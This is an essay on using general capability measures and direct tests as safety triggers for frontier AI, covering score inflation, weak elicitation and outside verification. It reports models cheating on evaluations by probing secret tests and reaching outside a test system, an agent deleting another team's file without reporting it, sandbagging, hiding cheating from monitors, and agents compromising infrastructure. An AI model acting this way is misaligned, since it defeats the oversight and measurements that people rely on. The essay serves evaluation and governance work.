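OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. To score 80.3%, the best model must have passed some of the broken tasks. It could have done so without knowing the answers, because some of the tests accepted incomplete work.

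A developer can also inflate a score by testing several versions of a model privately and publishing only the best result. Suppose ten versions are equally capable, and each score has an error with a standard deviation of 2.5 index points. The best score will be 3.8 points too high on average, equivalent to about three months of progress. A public leaderboard has this bias if it lets companies withdraw weak results. Its operator can remove most of the bias by publishing the score of every version it tests.

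An inflated score is a fairly safe error if a trigger depends on the level of capability, because it makes the safeguards start too early. An inflated score is more dangerous if the trigger depends on the pace of progress. If contamination raised scores at the end of the baseline period and testers then switched to clean benchmarks, recent progress would look slower than it was.

### Reasons to score low

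Once a high score means a developer must add safeguards, the developer has a reason to want a low score, since safeguards can make a product noticeably worse. For example, Anthropic says the classifiers on Claude Fable 5.1 will still block some harmless requests because the company chose a wide safety margin.

Weak elicitation is probably the easiest way to get a low score, because the developer only has to do less work. The effect varies a lot. An experimental scaffold more than doubled the speed-up that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved on low-level code. Elicitation made much less difference on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. When Anthropic told Mythos 5.1 to keep trying each time it stopped early, the model's average rose only from 11.80 to 12.61 out of 16 steps. A developer that skipped this work could truthfully report the lower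 score, and outsiders would find it hard to show that it had done so deliberately.

A developer that computes its own index can also understate its new model's gains by favouring benchmarks on which the model improved little.

Changing the baseline can hide an acceleration even if every score is accurate. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 partly against the trend since Mythos Preview, which is reasonable after a single jump. Comparing each new model only with the most recent trend would be a problem. If the pace rose by 20% between each report and the next, no single comparison would come close to a doubling, but after four increases the pace would be 2.07 times its starting level. The fixed baseline in Anthropic's policy limits this risk, although the company has reworded its threshold more than once.

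A developer can also withhold the evidence behind its conclusions. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 brought no dramatic acceleration, based partly on internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research. It redacted many of those measures from its public risk report, and outsiders can't tell whether a redaction protects research or hides an inconvenient result. METR had more access, but it based its view of how capable the model might be partly on a source it could not disclose.

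### Testing Claude Fable 5 with its safeguards on

Safeguards can lower a model's score, as independent testers found with Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains that classifiers screened every prompt for topics such as biology, cybersecurity and AI engineering. In Anthropic's apps, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered any prompt the classifiers flagged, and one app recorded the switch only in a separate log. Testers who connected to the model directly got a refusal instead, and had to decide whether to retry the question on Opus 4.8 or count it as a failure.

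Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful tasks, calculated scores both ways:

| Test | Refused questions retried on Opus 4.8 | Refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (composite) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18%, second place | 55.56%, 94th place |

The composite score barely changed, while the science score collapsed. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. A general index could therefore look almost normal while providing very little information about the areas most relevant to weapons and cyberattacks.

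Other testers had similar problems. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. It succeeded on 22.8% of the tasks it did entirely by itself, compared with a success rate of 17.6% on tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, though the two groups may also have differed in difficulty. The organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles declined to run its verified tests because the puzzles are secret and Anthropic required users to let it keep prompts for 30 days.

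Testing a model with its safeguards on is a reasonable way to learn what customers receive, but using the result as a trigger is circular, because the safeguards lower the score that is supposed to show whether the model needs them. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 is almost exactly as good at cyber tasks as Opus 4.8, because Fable 5.1's classifiers intercept all the tests. Someone who saw only that result might conclude that the model didn't need the classifiers, even though a thief who stole the weights could run the model without them.

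Anthropic reports cyber results for Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off, which is the right choice for assessing risk. A rule based on a general measure should require developers to do the same and to give outside testers access to the model without safeguards. Otherwise, testers can check only the score with safeguards on, which is less useful for assessing risk.

### What outsiders could detect

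The four general measures differ in which distortion is easiest and in how much an outsider could find out.

| Measure | Easiest way to lower the reading | What an outsider could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | Choosing a baseline or test data that makes the new model's gain look small | Total operations, from records of chips and electricity, but not the adjustment for better algorithms |
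| Task horizon | Using a weak scaffold, or setting a short time or token limit | An unusually low result for a public model, by repeating the test with a better scaffold |
| Composite index | Choosing which benchmarks and models to count | Disagreement with independent indices, but only for public models |
| Research productivity | Wording a survey to favour low answers, or counting only some kinds of work | Almost nothing without access to staff and internal records |

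Research productivity is the hardest of the four metrics to audit. METR could identify the flaws in Anthropic's February survey because the company gave it more information than the public had.

Outside testers also depend on the companies they test. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published in June about the model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) says the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

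### How cheating changes a score

That evaluation produced the clearest example of reward hacking ruining a general measure. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. Its estimated 50% task horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these runs:

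| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. That is 4.6 doublings, or more than 16 months of progress at the November pace. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

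None of the three methods is clearly right for a safety trigger. Counting cheats as failures can underestimate a model that could have done the task honestly, while counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs left METR without data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. A rule should require testers to close the loophole and run the task again, although they may not have time to do so before a release.

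Cheating is also common in other tests, but its frequency varies greatly between models. The security firm Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to publish results for many models. Its reward-hacking test gives AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures how often they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report.

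InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Models from the same company can also differ widely, since two versions of Gemini 4 cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs. We can't tell from these rates how much cheating would inflate a capability score, because the tasks have a different purpose. But the rates vary too much for anyone to correct for cheating by subtracting the same amount from every model's score.

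AISI found a narrower range in its cybersecurity tests, where five models tried to cheat in between 7.8% of runs (Mythos Preview) and 14.1% (GPT-5.4), according to *最新安全评估报告：GPT、Claude五款模型集体作弊* (茄子, 2026). AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear trend with capability and suggests that training methods matter more. On a task that was accidentally impossible, one model persisted to the point of running code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing system.

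Asking models whether they had cheated did not work well. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. AISI therefore has people review transcripts and also uses an AI monitor. It believes no undetected cheating has affected its published results, though it admits these methods may work less well on stronger models.

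*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) directly measured how much cheating raised scores. Kouremetis gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and examined all 1,518 attempts. With the basic instructions, the models passed 41.5% of tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so cheating doubled their average odds of success. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, that would add about seven index points, or five and a half months of progress.

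Under the strictest instructions not to cheat, the share of attempts that involved cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more when told not to, and some of the cheating moved from searching the web to probing the test equipment. Earlier audits had found far less. The US standards institute NIST, for example, found cheating in 0.3% of logs from another cybersecurity test, Cybench, but cautions that its review may have missed cases.

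### Sandbagging

Sandbagging is more dangerous to a trigger than reward hacking because it lowers the score. Suppose a model that could pass 73% of a benchmark deliberately fails one in five of the tasks it could do. Its score falls to 58%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, that is a drop of 6.6 index points, or about five months of progress. If the model also failed a fifth of the tasks it could do in a test of its task horizon, and its slope there were 0.6, the task length at which it succeeded half the time would fall by about 45%, or three months of progress.

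A test supervisor can often confirm reward hacking by finding the forbidden action in the transcript. Sandbagging can be harder to confirm because it may leave only a wrong answer that looks like an honest mistake.

Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1, but the model is among the best Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which the company takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the safety group Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol was far less likely than GPT-5.5 to write that it was being tested. The model may have detected the tests less often, or it may have stopped writing about them. The first explanation would be a reason to trust its scores more, and the second a reason to trust them less.

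### Whether an aggregate is harder to game

An index is harder to distort than a single test because each component has only a small effect on the overall score. Suppose an index averages 40 equally weighted benchmarks, each with a slope of 0.1. If contamination doubles a model's odds of success on one of them, its index score rises by less than 0.2 points. A developer would have to distort many benchmarks to move the index by several points.

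Using many benchmarks does not protect the index when the same weakness affects all of them. If a poor scaffold halves a model's odds of success on every benchmark, its score falls by 6.9 points, whether the index has 40 benchmarks or 400. Low limits on reasoning time have the same kind of effect, as does sandbagging by a model that recognises tests in general. The results would still be consistent across benchmarks, so the estimate could look quite precise.

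Cheating can spread between tasks too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 AI agents based on six frontier models. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, agents cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% after seeing an empty record. Some agents copied cheats even after a reviewer had rejected them. Testers can reduce this risk by keeping runs separate, but that is harder when the test measures how well agents work as a team.

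Commercial pressure also discourages developers from deliberately lowering an aggregate score. Customers compare general scores, so a company that made its model look weak to avoid safeguards might lose sales. A poor score on a weapons test would not put off most customers, and may even be good publicity. However, the company can advertise one set of results and use another for its safety decisions. Anthropic's index is mostly private, and OpenAI now has its own version of the Epoch index, which *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses. A developer could keep the two sets of results from diverging by promising to use the same scaffold and reasoning settings for both.

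Outside replication is the best protection for public models. Several organisations run the same tests independently, so a large discrepancy would probably attract attention. Their results can still share the tests' weaknesses. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark of that name "Flawed". It also notes that Epoch substantially upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, so a rise in scores around then may partly reflect better testing.

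An aggregate is harder to game than one direct test if the model is public, the benchmarks are varied and independent testers can remove the safeguards. These conditions are least likely to hold for models that a company uses only for its own research. The company doesn't need high scores to attract customers to such models, and outsiders usually can't test them, so it can use a weak scaffold or a favourable set of benchmarks with little risk of contradiction.

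## Combining general metrics with direct tests

Direct tests saturate, and general measures can miss a large difference in one dangerous skill. A developer can use both, but then needs a rule for when their results conflict.

### Three positions

One option is to replace direct tests with a general measure. A developer can set an index score or a task horizon well in advance, but must keep writing new weapons tests as models master the old ones. A general trigger also helps protect against dangers that nobody has thought to test for. But setting the trigger still requires direct tests on several generations of models, and the result may not hold for the next generation. The gap in exploit-writing between Mythos 5 and Opus 5 suggests this risk. Replacement makes most sense for automated research, because fast progress is itself the danger there.

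Another option is to use general measures only to decide which models need the full direct tests, as the Frontier Model Forum and Heim and Koessler suggest for compute. The developer then decides whether to restrict a product based on the direct tests, which provide the evidence closest to real harm, and avoids testing every model in full. The drawback is that a dangerous model below the threshold doesn't get the full tests. At leading companies, all flagship models exceed the threshold, so decisions about them depend entirely on the direct tests, which have their own faults.

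The most cautious option is to add safeguards if either measure crosses its threshold. This is reasonable because missing a dangerous model could contribute to a catastrophe, while a false alarm loses some sales and annoys legitimate users. But general ability rarely falls from one flagship model to the next. Once a model has crossed the general threshold, nearly all its successors will too, and they will need safeguards whatever the direct test shows. A developer that had carefully removed virology from its training data would gain nothing from doing so. An either-or rule therefore needs a way for developers to drop the safeguards, such as by making a strong case that the model lacks the dangerous skill.

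### An example with invented error rates

Suppose a general measure misses 10% of dangerous models and flags 30% of safe ones, while a direct test misses 20% of dangerous models and flags 5% of safe ones. If their errors are independent, a rule that requires both to flag a model catches 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of dangerous models and misses 28%. A rule that requires at least one flag misses 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%.

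| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Safe models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| General measure alone | 10% | 30% |
| Direct test alone | 20% | 5% |
| Both must flag the model | 28% | 1.5% |
| Either may flag the model | 2% | 33.5% |

If a developer uses a general metric as a gate for direct tests, it catches a dangerous model only when both flag it. It therefore misses more dangerous models than it would by directly testing every model, but it runs many fewer tests. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and the gate flags nine of them along with 27 safe ones. The developer then runs 36 direct tests instead of 100, and misses an average of 2.8 dangerous models instead of 2. Even with a perfect direct test, it would miss the one dangerous model that the gate did not flag.

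Whether the either-or rule is worth its false alarms depends on how common dangerous models are and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Compared with the direct test alone, the rule catches 18 percentage points more of the dangerous models but also flags 28.5 points more of the safe ones. If one model in ten is dangerous, the rule is worth using when a miss is more than about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm. If one in a hundred is dangerous, a miss has to be more than about 157 times as harmful. A catastrophe would easily meet either condition, but a modest increase in cybercrime might not.

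### When both measures fail together

The two measures often won't fail independently, because weak elicitation can lower both scores. Suppose a fifth of evaluations have weak elicitation, and that in these the general measure misses 30% of dangerous models and the direct test misses 60%. In the rest, they miss 5% and 10%. The overall rates are still 10% and 20%, but the chance that both miss the same model is now:

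0.2 × 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 4%

The either-or rule therefore misses twice as many dangerous models as before, and nine in ten of these misses come from the evaluations with weak elicitation. A developer that knew only the overall error rates would not notice the problem.

| How the misses overlap | Missed if either may flag | Missed if both must flag |
|---|---|---|
| The measures never miss the same model | 0% | 30% |
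| Independent | 2% | 28% |
| Weak elicitation in a fifth of evaluations | 4% | 26% |
| The direct test misses every model the general measure misses | 10% | 20% |

When both measures tend to miss the same models, a rule that requires both works slightly better, but an either-or rule loses much of its benefit. A developer using the either-or rule should therefore choose measures that fail for different reasons. For example, raw training compute and records of what staff get done with a model don't depend on elicitation. Better elicitation would help even more. If every evaluation were as good as the better four-fifths in this example, the either-or rule would miss only 0.5% of dangerous models.

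### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template policy for companies whose models are well behind the leaders. The company first runs cheap benchmarks. Some measure general ability, such as MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in many subjects. Others test skills more closely related to a hazard, such as ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures on which human experts score 79%. METR leaves the exact score limits blank, but wants the limits for general benchmarks set below the best scores of early 2024 and those for hazard-related benchmarks set well below expert level.

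The company can skip fuller tests only if its model is under every limit and has had no special training on chemical or biological data. If the hazard benchmarks had the same error rates as the direct test in the example, 2% of dangerous models would skip the full tests, compared with 10% if the company used the general measure alone. The training data condition also covers specialised biology models that a general index could miss.

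In the full tests, the company looks for tasks that anyone with the dangerous capability could do but that the model can't, even when testers try as hard as a determined attacker would. An internal committee and an outside organisation review the results and decide which capabilities the company can rule out. If it can't rule one out, it has to add the safeguards for that capability, or halt development and deployment until it does. It repeats the tests at least every six months, and sooner if effective compute has grown fourfold.

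METR also asks the company to forecast how much training compute would take its models over the limits, and to discuss the forecast with an outside auditor every three to six months. This gives the company some warning before a model exceeds the limits. But any competitive model would now exceed limits based on early 2024, so the template as written mainly suits companies that build small or specialised models.

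### Anthropic's former two-stage assessment

Until February 2026, Anthropic also used a simple preliminary assessment to decide which models needed full tests. Anthropic used the 4× interval and the six-month limit to check whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. The official in charge of the policy could also order full tests at any time. A model that met none of these conditions needed no further testing.

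The comprehensive assessment was supposed to take about a month. Staff had to identify the most likely ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe, then test a version without safety training for the skills these would require. The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy made the final decision, and they had to share their reasoning with the board before deploying the model. Unlike METR's template, the policy gave outsiders no part in the decision, although the company expected to ask experts for advice in high-stakes cases.

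Both designs put the burden of proof on the developer. If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to treat the model as above it. This default makes the direct test more cautious. Suppose it cuts the test's misses from 20% to 5% but raises its false alarms from 5% to 25%. With the same gate in front of the test, the developer would miss 14.5% of dangerous models instead of 28%, and would restrict 7.5% of safe ones instead of 1.5%. Most of the remaining misses would come from the gate, so improving the gate would be the priority.

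### Trigger points in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for AI companies to comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute has reproduced online, covers severe risks. Companies that sign the Code choose "trigger points" at which they run lighter-touch evaluations, such as automated benchmarks. They can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, the number of people with access, or the tools a model can use. Depending on the results, they may have to test more widely or carry out a full assessment.

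A company must complete a full assessment before putting a model on the market, so trigger points matter most during development, when the company may already be using the model internally. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) lists possible trigger points, including each doubling of effective compute, the end of each phase of post-training, and the moment before a model gets new tools or starts running important internal operations. This is better than relying on compute alone, because a new tool can make a model more dangerous without further training.

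The Code also exempts a model from outside testing for a given risk if it is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the older one on both general benchmarks and benchmarks for that risk, apart from negligible differences, and the company must have no other reason to think the risk has grown. A clear rise in either score disqualifies the model, so either kind of benchmark can trigger testing, as in METR's template.

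A weakness of the shortcut is that the company chooses the benchmarks, judges which differences are small, and decides how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the company has to define measurable risk tiers in advance, so it can't adjust its tolerance just before a release. This is only a partial constraint, because the company can still revise its tiers if it explains the change and sends the new version to the EU's AI Office.

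Either-or rules for the safeguards themselves are less common, but METR's example framework contains one for automated research. A model reaches the risk tier if it succeeds half the time on realistic machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or if it more than doubles the speed of researchers' work. The company must have stronger security before it develops such a model. Public models with task horizons of up to 27 hours have probably met the first condition, unless realistic projects are much harder than METR's tasks. If a model has met it, a company with this rule would not have to settle the argument about how much the model had sped up its researchers' work.

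### Reading several automation metrics together

Measures of automated research are also more useful in combination. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, covering how much research AI does, how fast AI is progressing, and whether people can still supervise the work. The paper recommends reading them together because each has weaknesses that others can offset.

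One metric is the capital share of research spending:

capital share = (compute costs for R&D / total R&D spending) × 100

Suppose a company spends $3 billion on computing power for research and $1 billion on staff and everything else, a capital share of 75%. The next year it spends $9 billion and $1 billion, raising the share to 90%. The share may have risen because AI agents are doing work the company would otherwise have hired people to do. But it could also have risen because the company did a larger training run or chips became more expensive. If a breakdown of the company's computing use showed that the percentage used by internal agents had grown from 5% to 30%, automation would be a much more likely explanation.

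Another metric is how researchers spend their time. Software would classify their on-screen activity as, for example, writing code, designing experiments or reviewing an AI's work. A shift from writing code to directing and reviewing AI would be strong evidence of automation. The same data would show whether people still checked the AI's work. Staff may reasonably object to such close monitoring, so a company would probably have to report only totals for large groups.

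Companies would also count subversion incidents, in which an AI system doing real work tries to sabotage an experiment, insert a hidden weakness into code or manipulate test results. For each incident, they would record its severity, how they detected it, and whether it looked deliberate or like a misunderstanding. A raw count could be misleading, because if incidents double while agents work four times as many hours, the rate has halved. A low count could also come from either a well-behaved model or one that hides its misbehaviour.

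A rising capital share would be more worrying if researchers were also spending less time on review and the incident rate was increasing, and less worrying if review time had kept pace with the agents' output. Chan and colleagues give a similar example, in which a company uses AI for more high-stakes decisions while defects in AI-generated work become more common.

These metrics would mostly be poor early triggers because they measure automation that has already happened. They can also miss the most important change. AI might do nearly all the research while people still choose its direction. If AI then took over that last task, progress could speed up dramatically while the metrics barely moved. Chan and colleagues leave it to later work to decide how to respond to different patterns, so a developer would still have to set the trigger values itself.

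Companies already publish some of the 14 metrics. Scores on AI-research tasks, tests for misaligned behaviour and staff surveys are fairly common. In September 2026, OpenAI added data on how long agents ran, how many experiments there were per researcher and how often people had to intervene. It also divided agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results, and showed how some of its computing power had moved between groups of models. One of its simplest measures was the number of daily posts in an internal channel where researchers ask other teams for technical help. That number had fallen as agents took over troubleshooting.

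The OpenAI report has no figures for capital share, researchers' own time, or defects in AI-written work. It discloses that agents compromised the company's research infrastructure in July, but doesn't give an incident rate that outsiders could track. It also doesn't compare how much AI speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up other research, which Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track. Surveys would be a fairly cheap way to start.

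### Who should compute and check the numbers

Developers have to do most of the measuring, since they have the models and the internal records. But they have often not stated their rules precisely enough for anyone to check. In a 2025 comparison of company frameworks, the Future of Life Institute found no clear link between Anthropic's or OpenAI's thresholds and particular tests. xAI did set numerical thresholds, such as requiring its model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, but it did not tie them to specific safeguards. A developer can combine two measures under a fixed rule only if each has a threshold and a stated consequence for crossing it.

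Outside evaluators have less reason to want a particular result, but they need more evidence than a company's report. Without other evidence, such as its own tests, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's February risk report.

The EU Code gives evaluators better conditions than they often get. Companies must normally use qualified outside evaluators and give them enough time, with 20 business days as a guide for most evaluations. METR had ten for Mythos 5.1. Evaluators should also get access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards, which would avoid the problem that testers had with Fable 5. Once a model is on the market, a company normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. One loophole is that a company may go ahead without outside evaluators if it looks early for qualified ones, finds none,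 and allows for the extra uncertainty.

Evaluators can check a company's index by repeating only some of its tests. Suppose a company computes an index from 40 benchmarks and uses a weak scaffold on eight of them. An evaluator who repeats ten benchmarks chosen at random has a 92% chance of including at least one of the eight. This works only if the evaluator chooses the sample after the company has submitted its scores, and uses a good scaffold of its own. Repeating the tests would not detect sandbagging, because the model could underperform for the evaluator too.

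Unlike private evaluators, governments can require access to models that a company uses only internally, and they can collect the same data from every company. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive metrics, such as capital share and subversion incidents, confidentially to governments, which might publish only industry-wide totals. This would protect commercial secrets, but the totals could hide one company that was automating much faster than the rest.

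Independent figures are useful even when nobody suspects dishonesty. In August 2026, IFP, an American think tank, noted that Anthropic's benchmarks suggested a new, higher trend line for its recent models, while Epoch AI's showed no recent acceleration. The two organisations use different tests and cover different models, so both could be right, but a government deciding whether a threshold had been crossed would need to know why their results differed. IFP wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, to have a budget of at least $84 million a year, and recommends developing technology to verify how companies use their chips.

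Staffing is a serious constraint on government verification. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. They had assumed that the heaviest duties would apply to five to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models could exceed the Act's compute threshold within a few years. A trigger with many false alarms adds little work for a company with one new model to test, but it could overwhelm a regulator that has to read all the resulting reports. The drafters therefore suggested raising the threshold or adding capability measures to it.

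In a workable arrangement, developers would run the tests under rules they had set in advance, outside evaluators would repeat a random sample, and governments would receive the results for both internal and public models. Voluntary agreements could cover most of the first two parts. The third probably needs a law, because a company has little commercial reason to let outsiders test a model it doesn't plan to sell.
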